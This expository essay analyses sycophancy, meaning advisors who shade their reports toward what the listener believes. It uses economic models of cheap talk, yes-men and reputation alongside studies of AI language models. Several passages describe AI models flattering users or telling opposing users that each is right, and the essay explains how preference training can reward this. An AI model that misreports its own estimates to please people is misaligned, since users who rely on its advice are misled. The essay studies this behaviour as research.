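# Sycophancy as strategic misreporting: models and evidence on advisors who say what the decision-maker wants to hear

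## The advisor, the decision-maker and the incentive to please

Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Economists treat it as a problem of incentives. An advisor knows something that a decision-maker needs, but the advisor's pay or standing depends on how much the decision-maker likes the advice. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the same word for language models that agree with their users too readily. Both groups want to know what such an advisor will report, and how much of what the advisor knows reaches the decision-maker.

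Doctors face this problem when they tell dying patients how long they have to live. Lamont and Christakis (2001), in *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, surveyed doctors who had just referred cancer patients to five hospices in Chicago. They asked each doctor for a best estimate of how long the patient would live. Twenty questions later, they asked what the doctor would say if the patient or family insisted on a figure. Doctors gave estimates for 300 patients. They would have shared the same estimate with 111 patients, given no figure to 68, and given a different figure to 121. For 85 of those 121, the figure was longer than the doctor's own estimate, by a median of 31 days.

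The doctors' median estimate was 75 days, and the median they would have told patients was 90. The patients who would have received a figure lived a median of 26 days. So most of the gap between what patients would have heard and how long they lived came from honest error, and the rest came from the doctors' shading. Lamont and Christakis recorded what doctors intended to say, not what they actually told patients, and did not ask them why the figures they would give differed from their own estimates. Kindness would explain many of the differences, though not obviously those for the 36 patients who would have heard a shorter estimate than the doctor's own. But the comparison holds whatever the motive, because it is between what a doctor would say and what the same doctor thought.

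### A worked example

Suppose a decision-maker is considering an investment. Her decision depends on its true return, which is called the *state* and written θ. Before she hears any advice, she expects a return of 10 per cent, with a variance of 4, so anything from 8 to 12 per cent would not surprise her. This belief is her *prior*. The advisor knows her prior and also has private evidence, the *signal* s, which equals the true return plus random noise with a variance of 4. In this example, s is 2 per cent.

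He should not conclude that the return is 2. The signal is noisy, and the prior carries information too. Bayes' rule weights each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance, and here the two precisions are equal. His *own estimate* t therefore lies halfway between them:

t = 10 + ½ × (2 − 10) = 6.

The remaining uncertainty has a variance of 2. He then gives a *report*, written m, which can be any number. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, build their model of an AI company on the same arithmetic. They call a report sycophantic if it is closer to the prior than the advisor's own estimate is, and exaggerated if it is farther away.

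| Report m | Kind of report | Expected squared error if she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Sycophantic: repeats her prior | 18 |
| 8 | Sycophantic: goes halfway back to her prior | 6 |
| 6 | Truthful | 2 |
| 4 | Exaggerated | 6 |
| 2 | Exaggerated: gives the raw signal as if it were an estimate | 18 |

A *sycophantic report* is closer to what the evaluator believes or wants than the advisor's own estimate warrants. The *evaluator* is whoever rewards the advisor. Here that is the decision-maker, but it may also be a supervisor or a stranger who grades an AI model's answers.

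A more familiar definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to Sharma and colleagues, is a model's tendency to match a user's beliefs rather than the truth. This definition works well for arithmetic and trivia but badly for forecasts, where nobody knows the truth yet. If the return in the example turns out to be 8, the advisor who said 8 was right by luck but was still a sycophant. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) likewise drops the requirement that a sycophantic answer be false.

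Judging the advisor against his own estimate also settles how much deference is proper. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue in *BASIL* that the listener's opinion may be evidence, and that a rational advisor should give it weight. In the example, giving it proper weight moves the advisor from 2 to 6, and only the further move from 6 to 8 is sycophancy. To find this excess in language models, Atwell and colleagues compare the probability a model gives when the user holds an opinion with the probability it gives when an unnamed third party holds the same one. But a model's own estimate, unlike the 6 in the example, can't be observed directly. Researchers have to infer it from what the model says under other conditions, and they can disagree about which conditions give the fair baseline.

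Sycophancy also comes in degrees. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) imagine an employee who has met the clients and is nearly certain that a deal will fail, while the boss is convinced it will close. The employee says that it may not work out but there is still hope. He has moved part of the way towards the boss's view without endorsing it, much like the advisor who says 8.

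The harm from this shading depends on whether the decision-maker can undo it. If she knows that the advisor always moves his report halfway from his estimate to her prior, she hears 8, infers 6, and loses nothing. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) calls this the innocuous version of the problem, in which speakers change their words and listeners work back to the meaning. The harm comes when she underestimates the shading, or when the advisor gives the same report for different estimates, so that she cannot tell which one he held.

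### Error, warmth and fixed preferences

An advisor who reports a return of 6 because a misleading signal led him to believe it has made an honest error if the return turns out to be 11. As far as one can tell from the survey, the hospice doctors' estimate of 75 days, when actual survival was 26, was also an honest error, although the doctors may have deceived themselves before they misled any patients.

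Warmth is also distinct from sycophancy. "I know you had hopes for this one, and I'm sorry, but I'd put it at 6" is kind but not sycophantic. Researchers mostly agree. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours of AI models from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Behaviours that favoured the user's position averaged above 1.1, whether the model agreed openly or only framed things the user's way. Behaviours that deferred to the user as a person through tone or softened feedback averaged 0.14, close to neutral. The experts did consider open flattery sycophantic, rating unwarranted praise at 1.74. Praise fits the definition used here whenever it is also an estimate of something, as "this is a brilliant essay" is an estimate of the essay's quality. Experimenters can also separate tone from substance. In *Sycophantic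 AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave their sycophantic and neutral chatbots identical instructions on tone and varied only how each treated the user's views.

An advisor with a fixed preference for one option is harder to tell apart from a sycophant. Morris describes a financial advisor who wants to off-load surplus stock and so always wants the client to invest more. In the running example this salesman might also say 8, and that one report would not distinguish him from a sycophant. If the numbers are reversed, so that the decision-maker expects 2 and the signal reads 10, the advisor's own estimate is again 6, but the salesman still says 8 while the sycophant says 4. Telling them apart requires changing what the listener believes, which is why tests of AI models ask the same question many times in the voices of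 believers and doubters.

### Cheap talk

In the example so far, the advisor could say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker could not check it. Economists call such communication *cheap talk*, meaning that the report affects payoffs only through what the listener infers from it. The decision-maker's inference should depend on what the advisor would have said if his evidence had been different, which in turn depends on what she would infer. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, his for reporting and hers for interpreting reports, in which neither would gain by changing only their own.

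Every cheap-talk game has a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the advisor's reports are unrelated to what he knows, so the decision-maker ignores them. Because she ignores them, he has no reason to make them informative. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that this equilibrium exists even when the two have identical interests.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an advisor whose interests differ somewhat from the decision-maker's. In the simplest version of the model, the state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the advisor sees it exactly. The decision-maker wants her action to match the state, while the advisor wants it to be higher by a small fixed bias, say 0.1. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the action it wants.

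Complete honesty cannot last. If she believed every figure, he would add 0.1 to each. She would learn to subtract 0.1, and he would then add more. Vague language can survive where precise language fails. Suppose he has just two messages, "low" and "high", with a dividing line at x. When she hears "low" she acts on the middle of the lower interval, x/2; when she hears "high" she acts on the middle of the upper one, (1 + x)/2. The line holds only if an advisor who sees a state of exactly x is indifferent between the two messages. The action he wants, x + 0.1, must then lie midway between her two possible actions:

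x + 0.1 = x/2 + 1/4, which gives x = 0.3.

So her action is either 0.15 or 0.65. A third message is impossible because the same condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. Even if the lowest of three intervals had zero length, the other two would need lengths of 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the range's total length of 1.

Hearing "low" or "high" reduces the decision-maker's expected squared error from 0.083 with no advice to 0.031, a fall of 63 per cent. "Low" is the more precise message because it covers the narrower range, so an advisor who wants a high action is more believable when he argues against his own interest. Three messages become possible if the bias is halved to 0.05, but only babbling remains if it rises to 0.25. Crawford and Sobel proved the general result that the advisor in effect reports only which interval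 the state lies in, and that closer interests allow more informative reports. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplies a correct proof, so the theorem stands. An advisor who wanted the highest possible action whatever the state, like Morris's salesman, could convey nothing by cheap talk if the decision-maker knew his preference.

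### When the bias follows the listener

A sycophant does not fit this model as it stands, because his bias has no fixed direction. He wants the action to be higher when the evidence falls short of the decision-maker's expectation and lower when it exceeds it. Over many cases the two biases roughly cancel, so a decision-maker who checks whether his forecasts are too high or too low on average will find nothing wrong. To detect the bias, she would have to notice that his forecasts stay too close to what she already thought.

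The interval argument still applies, with a different result. Suppose the state again lies between 0 and 1, so the decision-maker expects 0.5, and the advisor wants an action halfway between the truth and her expectation. He can again credibly send at most two distinct messages, but the cutoff between them can now fall anywhere. This is because an advisor who sees a state exactly at the cutoff x wants the action x/2 + 1/4, which is midway between her two possible actions whatever x is. The most informative cutoff is 0.5, which lets him credibly tell her whether the truth is better or worse than she thinks, but not by how much. Even so, her expected squared error falls by three quarters. This advisor cares about what she does. An advisor who earns approval for the words themselves is in a different position, because he still gets his reward if she privately discounts what he says.

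A sycophant also gives different people different answers, whereas an advisor with a fixed bias misleads everyone in the same direction and may be caught by people who compare notes. Cheng and Reshidi illustrate this with two conversations about intermittent fasting, one with a user who has heard that it works and one with a user who suspects it is a fad. The assistant tells both users that they are right and cites studies to support each view.

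### What "strategic" means

Economists call such reporting strategic. The word has at least three senses and is easy to misread when the advisor is a language model.

In its weakest sense, "strategic" describes only what the payoff rewards. If pleasing reports earn more than accurate ones, they tend to become common, and a model of the incentive predicts them whether the advisor calculates or acts from habit. Most recent research on AI models needs no stronger sense. Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs without assuming intention, because researchers can't observe it in most experiments.

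In a second sense, the company that builds the model chooses the strategy. In Cheng and Reshidi's account, the company commits in advance to a reporting policy, a rule for turning the model's conclusions into answers for the user. The company cannot consider each question as it arrives, but it can set the rule when it trains the model, which then applies it.

The third sense is deliberate deception, in which the advisor holds one estimate and states another so that the listener will believe it. People certainly do this. In 1967 the American military command in Vietnam insisted on a ceiling of 300,000 for its count of enemy forces. According to the CIA's history of the period, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, military officers later admitted they had known at the time that the ceiling was set for political reasons and that the true number was almost certainly much higher. Some early writing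 on AI safety described sycophantic models in similar terms. Cotra's 2021 account, quoted in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, says sycophants do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy".

Neither the payoff sense nor the company-policy sense requires the advisor to intend anything. Deception does require intent, and showing it in a model would take evidence that the model misreports something it otherwise holds to be true. That evidence has to come from training experiments. The theory of cheap talk cannot supply it, because its equations are the same for a schemer and for a system that training has shaped to act like one.

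For AI assistants, this training is usually some form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a second system, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher with the reward model. If raters even slightly favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn that preference and optimisation can strengthen it. The size of this effect depends on how strong the preference is and how hard the developers optimise. It can happen even if nobody involved wants a sycophantic assistant. Reactions from ordinary users can have the same effect. Cheng and Reshidi note that OpenAI blamed the sycophancy of one 2025 update partly on giving too much weight to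 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7 per cent agreed that RLHF or similar preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy, though this measures expert opinion and does not test the claim. The rater, who is the evaluator here, typically judges the answer without having to act on it, whereas the user does have to act on it.

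## Theory: advisors paid for agreement

A client may rehire a consultant because she enjoyed his presentation, whether or not she followed his advice. The simplest model of an advisor rewarded in this way, for his words alone, gives him two concerns. He dislikes straying from his own estimate t, and he dislikes straying from what the evaluator believes, which in the running example is a return of 10 per cent. The *approval weight*, w, is the share of his payoff that comes from agreement. He picks the report m that minimises his loss:

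(1 − w)(m − t)² + w(m − 10)².

The loss is smallest where its derivative is zero, so (1 − w)(m − t) + w(m − 10) = 0, which gives

m = (1 − w)t + 10w.

The advisor's report is a weighted average of his own estimate, t, and the decision-maker's estimate, 10, with weight w on hers. If his estimate is 6 and w = 0.5, he reports 8. He moves his report toward her estimate by w(10 − t), so he distorts it most when they disagree most, which is also when she has the most to learn from him.

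The compromise depends on the penalties being squared. Squaring makes the penalty for a small departure from the truth almost zero, so any advisor with w above zero moves his report at least slightly toward the decision-maker's belief. If the penalties were proportional to distance instead, he would report his own estimate whenever w was below one half and her belief whenever it was above. This matters to her because she can work out his estimate from a report that mixes it with her belief, but not from one that only repeats her belief.

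### Working back from the report

A decision-maker who knows w can run the formula in reverse:

t = (m − 10w)/(1 − w).

When she hears 8 and uses the true w of 0.5, she computes (8 − 5)/0.5 = 6, which is his own estimate. If she thinks w is only 0.25, she computes (8 − 2.5)/0.75 = 7.33. If she takes the report at face value, she believes 8. The last column of the table gives her average squared error over all the signals the advisor might have received, when the true w is 0.5.

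| What she believes about w | What she infers from a report of 8 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (takes reports at face value) | 8 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 7.33 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 6 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 4 |
| Ignores the advisor | 10 | 4 |

Even a decision-maker who takes every report at face value does much better than she would with no advisor, because his reports are always on the correct side of her prior. Too much suspicion hurts a decision-maker more than too little. If she thinks w is 0.75, she reads a report of 8 as an estimate of 2, and on average she does no better than she would by ignoring him.

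She can learn the right correction without knowing anything about his motives if she eventually sees the investments' returns. For every point by which his reports differ from 10, the returns will differ from 10 by two points on average. But this only works if the reports are fine-grained. If w is 0.9 and he rounds to whole numbers, he will report 10 for every estimate between 5 and 15, so she can learn almost nothing about his estimate from the report.

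### When she does not know the weight

Suppose instead that she thinks the advisor is equally likely to be honest (w = 0) or to have a w of 0.5. A report of 8 could now come from an honest advisor whose evidence indicates 8 or a sycophant whose evidence indicates 6. By Bayes' rule, the chance that he is honest is about 91 per cent, because a sycophant reports a number as low as 8 only when his evidence is unusually bad. Her best guess is therefore 7.8. If he is in fact a sycophant, she has overestimated the return by almost two points, an error she could not have avoided with the information she had. A report close to 10, by contrast, is twice as likely to come from a sycophant as from an honest advisor.

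Over many cases this uncertainty raises her average squared error only from 2 to about 2.15, but the loss can be larger. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) analyses a close relative of the approval-weight model. Its advisor is an AI model that adds a push β to its signal in the direction the user already leans. Unlike in the approval-weight model, the push doesn't grow with the disagreement. A rational user can subtract the average push, but she can't tell variation in the push from evidence, so its variance adds to the noise in the signal. With the running example's variances of 4 for both the prior and the signal, she should give the advice a weight of one half if she knows β. If β has a variance of 4, the weight falls to one third and her expected squared error rises from 2 to 2.67, which removes one third of the benefit of having an advisor.

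The decision-maker therefore reacts to any sycophancy beyond what she expected, because she mistakes the excess for evidence for her own side. A naive decision-maker makes this mistake systematically because she underestimates the average level of sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's experimental results are consistent with users who discount sycophancy on average but not at the margin.

Larger rewards for agreement can make the problem worse. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in what they would naturally do and in how easily they can game the measure on which others judge them. As the rewards grow, their behaviour reveals more about their skill at gaming and less about what they would naturally do. For advisors, this means that a large bonus for agreement would make reports reveal more about who wants the bonus and less about the state.

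### Credulous decision-makers

*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies an advisor who, unlike the one in the approval-weight model, cares whether he is believed, and who faces both credulous and sophisticated decision-makers. The main example is a financial analyst who addresses a market. He wants the average response to exceed the truth by a fixed amount b, as the advisor does in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. A share α of investors believe whatever he tells them, and the rest know his incentives and infer the truth from what he says.

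In equilibrium the advisor reports the true state plus b/α. Suppose he wants the average investor to act as if the return were one point higher than it is (b = 1), and a quarter of investors are credulous (α = 1/4). He inflates his report by four points. When the true return is 5 he announces 9, so three quarters of investors infer 5 and one quarter act on 9. The average response is 6, as he wanted, so he has no reason to change his report.

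If only a tenth of investors are credulous, the advisor has to inflate his report by ten points to raise the average response by one. He still gets the average response he wants, but each credulous investor is worse off than if more investors were credulous. The sophisticated investors lose nothing in either case.

An advisor with a single client, who is credulous with probability one quarter, still inflates by four points but no longer gets what he wants. A sophisticated client acts one point below his target, and a credulous one acts three points above it. He inflates no further because a higher report would lose him as much with a credulous client as it would gain him with a sophisticated one.

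Kartik and colleagues get a similar result without credulous listeners by assuming that the advisor dislikes lying and dislikes big lies disproportionately. In both versions the advisor's words affect his payoff directly, as they do in the approval-weight model, and a sophisticated decision-maker learns the exact state, whereas Crawford and Sobel's advisor could convey only rough intervals. So a report can carry more information when the advisor's reward depends on his words than it would under pure cheap talk, as long as the decision-maker knows what the reward is.

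This result depends on the scale having no upper limit and on sophisticated listeners knowing the advisor's bias. On a scale of one to five stars, inflation pushes both the best cases and the merely good ones to five, so the decision-maker can't tell them apart. Kartik and colleagues contrast their result with a model by Morgan and Stocken, in which only the advisor knows whether he is biased. No equilibrium of that model reveals everything, even on a scale with no upper limit, because a biased advisor would pass off a lower state as a higher one.

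Credulity also changes the case for regulation. In pure cheap talk, the bias only destroys information, so a bank would gain by separating its analysts from its investment bankers and should do so without being required to. If customers are credulous, the bank can profit from the conflict of interest, which Kartik and colleagues see as a possible reason to make the separation compulsory.

### Why a firm might pay for agreement

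The approval weight has so far been left unexplained. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains why a firm with no taste for flattery might still reward agreement. The firm wants an employee, here the advisor, to find something out. The economist Robin Hanson, summarising the model in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the example of the best value for a design parameter. The firm can't see the advisor's effort, so it would like to pay for accuracy, but often nobody ever learns the right answer. The supervisor has a rough finding of her own, and the firm has nothing else to compare the report with, so it pays the advisor more when his report is closer to her finding.

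Paying an advisor for agreeing with his supervisor's finding is sensible when he can't find out what she thinks. Both observe the same state, so a careful advisor will tend to come closer to her finding than a careless one will. The scheme becomes a problem when he can also learn her view.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Everyone expects the state to be 0, with a variance of 1. The advisor's signal and the supervisor's finding each equal the state plus separate noise with a variance of 1. The advisor also picks up a hint of the supervisor's finding, perhaps from her questions in a meeting. The hint equals her finding plus further noise with a variance of 1.

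An honest advisor would give the hint some weight. It carries two layers of noise, so its precision is only ½, against 1 for his own signal and 1 for the prior. Dividing each by the total of 2.5 gives his own estimate:

t = 0.4 × signal + 0.2 × hint.

His pay, however, depends on matching her finding, including whatever errors it contains. Call the weights that match it best a for the signal and c for the hint. The signal has a variance of 2, the hint has a variance of 3, and their covariance is 1. Her finding has a covariance of 1 with the signal and 2 with the hint. Least squares then requires 2a + c = 1 and a + 3c = 2, so the best-paid report is

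m = 0.2 × signal + 0.6 × hint.

Suppose the advisor's signal is −3 and the hint is +1. His own estimate is −1, which is bad news, but he is paid most for reporting 0, the value everyone expected at the start.

With the same numbers, he would rather study the supervisor than the problem. The squared gap between his report and her finding averages 2 if he knows nothing, 1.5 if he has only his signal, and 0.67 if he has only the hint. Once he has the hint, his own research reduces the gap only from 0.67 to 0.6, so the hint removes most of his reason to work as well as giving him a reason to misreport.

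Even a supervisor who understands all of this can't recover his signal from the report. In the approval-weight model, the report depended on a single unknown, so she could solve for it. Here the report combines his signal with the random error in the hint, and she can't work out both from one number. With only her own finding, her expected squared error is 0.5. An honest report would reduce that to 0.36, but a conforming report reduces it only to 0.48 even if she interprets it perfectly, so conformity eliminates five sixths of the reduction in error she would get from an honest report.

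The firm therefore has to choose between effort and honesty. Any pay that depends on how closely the advisor's report matches the supervisor's view makes it profitable to conform. A flat wage removes the incentive to misreport, along with the incentive to work. Prendergast shows that the firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep reports honest. In the illustration, a flat wage looks most attractive when the advisor would do a reasonable amount of work anyway, or when the supervisor's views are so obvious that incentive pay would produce little effort.

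The inefficiency in Prendergast's model persists even when employees are indifferent to risk. It therefore doesn't depend on economists' common explanation for weak incentives, which is that employees dislike risk and pay that depends on results also depends on luck. The model also predicts that firms will centralise decisions more than they otherwise would. This may be because collecting an advisor's report takes time, and if the report is worth only a sixth of what it could be, as in the illustration, the supervisor may as well decide alone.

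Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, consider supervisors who use subjective evaluations to reward the employees they like. Senior managers could check those evaluations, but direct monitoring risks creating yes-men, because a supervisor who expects a check has reason to write what her own boss expects to read. Prendergast and Topel argue that firms do better with indirect remedies, such as bureaucratic rules and pay that depends less on performance.

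### Bosses who announce their opinions

Hanson admires Prendergast's model but thinks it misses something about real yes-men. A supervisor in the model should hide her opinion until the last moment. If she reveals it before the advisor starts work, he can match it without doing any work, and the incentive scheme fails. For the same reason, setting aside any gains from teamwork, she should stop her employees from comparing notes. But bosses who have yes-men usually make their views plain and encourage everyone to talk.

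Hanson offers two explanations. One is that bosses want to display dominance. The other, which he develops at length, is that bosses have to impress their own bosses. A senior manager who can't judge a decision directly may judge a supervisor by whether her subordinates agree with her, since someone whose whole team disagrees with her looks incompetent. She then wants agreement for its own sake and makes sure her staff know what to agree with. She also has to look open to dissent, because obvious pressure to conform would itself look incompetent. Her superiors could probably see through this, but exposing her might embarrass whoever promoted her. Hanson extends the argument to chief executives, who have to impress investors and customers.

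The objection is good, but Hanson's explanations are conjectures, and there are more ordinary reasons for a boss to speak first. For example, employees who have to act on their own estimates will act better if they know what she knows. Still, his second explanation changes the incentives, because the supervisor benefits from conformity and would resist a remedy that her firm ought to want. In Prendergast's model, the firm tolerates conformity as a side effect of paying for effort and would welcome a way to get rid of it.

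### Competition for promotion

Many firms reward employees by ranking them against each other, and this can also produce yes-men. Nyman and Cummins (2013), in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, model employees who gather private information for an investment decision and compete for a prize. Competition can lead them to make decisions that agree too much with preconceived notions. According to an earlier version of the work, *Yes-Men in Tournaments* (Nyman and Cummins, 2007), this happens when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little further information arrives after the decision. If the results soon became clear, an employee who had gone along with a bad idea would lose to a rival who hadn't.

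The firm may do best to cut the prize so far that nobody collects information, which resembles Prendergast's flat wage. Or it may do best to raise the prize until employees work harder than would be efficient, presumably because an employee with very good evidence has less reason to echo the supervisor's opinion. Nyman and Cummins find that individual contracts reduce the problem, as does giving the contestants similar tasks, so that the same uncertainties affect them all. The 2007 version also suggests evaluation by a committee, which dilutes any one supervisor's prior, though presumably very little if all the members share the same prior.

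### From supervisors to raters

Like Prendergast's supervisor, a person who grades an AI model's answers often can't observe the truth, so she compares each answer with what she believes. Training then favours answers that match the beliefs of people like her. The model usually has no information about which rater will grade a given answer, so one rater's peculiar opinions mostly average out over thousands of comparisons. But the model can learn to repeat misconceptions that many raters share.

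Opinions that users put in their prompts are closer to Prendergast's hint. When the user also grades the answer, as with thumbs-up ratings, the evaluator may have stated their belief outright in the prompt, like a boss who speaks first. A hired rater may not share the user's opinion, so the hint is weaker, but it still strongly influences some reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that, on questions they otherwise judged correctly, five reward models favoured the user's suggested wrong answer at rates from 12 to 87 per cent, depending on the model and the set of questions. This range suggests that the size of the effect depends on how developers build the reward model, as well as on the difficulty of grading without knowing the truth.

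Prendergast's conflict between effort and honesty carries over less well. A developer doesn't have to compensate a model for working hard. The flat wage has no close equivalent either, because a model can't learn from a reward that is the same for every answer. The nearest thing would be to leave out questions that raters can't judge, but the model's behaviour on those questions would then depend on the rest of its training. Developers can also pay raters to look up the answers to many questions, which Prendergast assumed the firm couldn't do.

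Decoding also gets harder because the person who reads the advice may not be the one whose beliefs shaped it. Suppose the raters believed the return would be 12, while the user expects 10. With w = 0.5 and the model's own estimate at 6, the report is 9. A user who knows w but assumes the model is deferring to her will infer an estimate of 8. To recover the 6, she would need to know what the raters believed. Many answers also aren't numbers. If the question is whether to invest at all, a model can't move its yes or no halfway toward someone else's belief, and a user who sees only the verdict can't calculate the model's own estimate from it.

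Competition between AI companies may add to the pressure to please. In *The Dark Side of Competitive Pressure* (Cummins and Nyman, 2002), firms know more than their customers about what would be good for the customers. When this advantage is relatively small, competition makes firms reluctant to act on information that customers would dislike. If the result applies to AI assistants, companies would feel the most pressure to please on questions where the assistant knows only slightly more than the user.

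In all of these models, someone rewards agreement, either on purpose or because they lack a better measure. Cheng and Reshidi call Prendergast's model conceptually close to their own, but in theirs nobody rewards agreement. Sycophancy arises because users are less likely to check an answer that confirms what they already believe.

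## Theory: advisors who want to look competent or unbiased

Someone who reads in her newspaper that scientists have achieved cold fusion will probably think less of the newspaper, even if she wishes the story were true. She considers cold fusion very unlikely, and careless newspapers print unlikely stories more often than careful ones do, so the story is evidence of carelessness. An editor who foresees this has a reason to hold back surprising news, even when he believes it and his readers want only the truth.

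Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) use this example in *Media Bias and Reputation* to introduce a model in which nobody pays the advisor to agree. The advisor cares only about his *reputation*, the evaluator's current belief that he is competent or, in other models, unbiased.

### A newspaper that nobody can check

Suppose the state is either 1 or 0, and readers give 1 a probability of 0.7. A good editor knows the state. A weak editor has a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. Each editor knows which kind he is, but readers don't, and they consider the two kinds equally likely. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that good editors always report the truth. If weak editors honestly report their signals too, good editors report 1 in 70 per cent of cases and weak ones in 62 per cent (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Bayes' rule then gives an editor's reputation after each report:

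after a report of 1: 0.70/(0.70 + 0.62) = 0.53

after a report of 0: 0.30/(0.30 + 0.38) = 0.44

A weak editor whose signal is 0 thinks the state is 0 with a probability of 63 per cent (0.24/0.38). If readers never learn the truth, he still gains by reporting 1, because it gives him a reputation of 0.53 instead of 0.44.

Weak editors can't always report 1, because then only good editors would report 0, and a report of 0 would prove that an editor was good. In equilibrium, both reports must earn an editor the same reputation, so weak editors must report 1 exactly as often as good ones do, in 70 per cent of cases. In the most informative equilibrium, weak editors report every signal of 1 truthfully and misreport 21 per cent of their signals of 0. They would misreport 9 per cent if readers gave state 1 a probability of 0.6, and 29 per cent at 0.75. The rate doesn't depend on the share of good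 editors, as long as there are some, because weak editors have to match how often good ones report 1.

A reader who follows a weak editor's reports will be right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if he were honest and 70 per cent if she relied on her prior alone. This small loss of accuracy falls entirely on the cases in which her prior is wrong. A weak editor reports state 0 correctly 63 per cent of the time, instead of the 80 per cent he would achieve by reporting honestly, while his reports in state 1 are slightly more accurate than his signals.

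Weak editors gain nothing in the end, because their reputation stays at 0.5 whatever they report. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that if good editors are rare and some slant would otherwise persist, a rule forcing editors to report honestly would make newspapers better off and readers no worse off.

Slanted news doesn't show that readers enjoy slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro make a similar point about a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which people rated studies of the death penalty as better done when the findings matched their own views. Someone who wanted only the truth would also put more trust in studies that agreed with them, so the experiment doesn't establish a taste for confirmation, though researchers often cite it as evidence of one. Some of Gentzkow and Shapiro's own illustrations are equally ambiguous. They quote a 1938 account of newspaper editors in the American South who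 personally opposed mob violence but condoned lynching in print, because their papers depended on local goodwill for revenue. Those readers were probably rewarding agreement itself, as the bosses of yes-men do.

### When the truth comes out

Now suppose readers learn the state with a fixed probability μ, whatever the editor reported. Good editors are never wrong, so if an editor's report turns out to be false, his reputation falls to zero. If weak editors are honest, a report that turns out to be true raises an editor's reputation to 1/(1 + 0.8) = 0.56.

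A weak editor with a signal of 0 can then compare two amounts. If the truth stays hidden, he gains 0.53 − 0.44 = 0.089 by reporting 1. If it comes out, he expects to lose (0.63 − 0.37) × 0.56 = 0.146, because 0 is more likely to be the true state. Honesty pays when

0.146μ ≥ 0.089(1 − μ), or μ ≥ 0.38.

Weak editors are therefore fully honest only if the truth comes out in at least about 38 per cent of cases. If it comes out in 20 per cent, they misreport 11 per cent of their signals of 0, about half as many as when it never does. These figures assume that an editor's payoff rises in proportion to his reputation. An editor who feared disgrace more than he valued praise would become honest even if the truth came out in fewer than 38 per cent of cases.

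Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts little slant in reports that readers can soon check, such as weather forecasts and sports predictions, and more in coverage that is harder to check, such as that of foreign wars or the effects of tax policy. They find that local sports columnists don't excessively favour their home teams when they forecast results. Competition should also reduce slant, because a rival may expose a false report, but it may not help if the same company owns the competing newspapers. Before the 2000 American presidential election, television news treated the two candidates more evenly in markets with more competition. This fits the prediction, although competitive markets may differ from others in ways that also affect the news.

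The assumption that μ is the same for both reports matters a great deal, and Cheng and Reshidi drop it in their model of an AI company.

### Why experts convey direction but not strength

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, advisors are honest if the truth always comes out. But the advisor in that model, an editor, receives one of only two possible signals, and evidence usually comes in degrees. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that when evidence comes in degrees, advisors are almost never honest, even if the evaluator always learns the truth.

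In the running example, the decision-maker expects a return of 10 per cent, the advisor's signal is 2, and his own estimate is 6. He doesn't know how talented he is, and she will judge his talent once she sees the actual return, knowing that talented advisors' signals are closer to it.

Suppose she expects him to report his own estimate. If he reports 6, she will work out that his signal was 2. But he expects the return to be about 6, so he expects her to conclude that his signal missed by about 4. He would look better if she thought his signal had been 6. An honest advisor with a signal of 6 would report 10 + ½ × (6 − 10) = 8, so he reports 8. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) derives this rule for any normally distributed prior and signal.

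An advisor with an approval weight of one half would also report 8, but because he dislikes disagreeing with the decision-maker. This advisor doesn't mind disagreeing and reports 8 to hide how extreme his signal was, since extreme signals are usually partly wrong.

The decision-maker can't work backwards from the advisor's report to his signal, as she could in the approval-weight model. If she learns that a report of 8 means a signal of 2, she will read 9 as a signal of 6, and he will report 9 instead. If she adjusts to that, he will report 9.5. Any reporting rule that lets her recover his signal gives him a reason to deviate from it, so no equilibrium reveals the signal exactly.

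The argument doesn't depend on the bell curve. If the evaluator expects honesty, some signals will look better than others once she compares them with the outcome. The advisor will claim whichever signal has the best expected effect on his reputation, which will be the one he received only by coincidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen find a few exceptions where the advisor reports honestly, such as when his signal is perfect or when nobody has any prior information about the state.

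Vaguer advice can still be credible. The running example has an equilibrium with two messages, in effect "above 10" and "below 10". An advisor says "below 10" whether the signal is 2 or 9. When the decision-maker hears this, she estimates the return at 8.87, which is the average return in such cases, so the message is imprecise but not biased. The two-message advice reduces her expected squared error from 4 to 2.73. An honest estimate would have reduced it to 2, so she gets 64 per cent of the benefit of honest advice. A bias towards her prior could reappear if the advisor also cared directly about accuracy.

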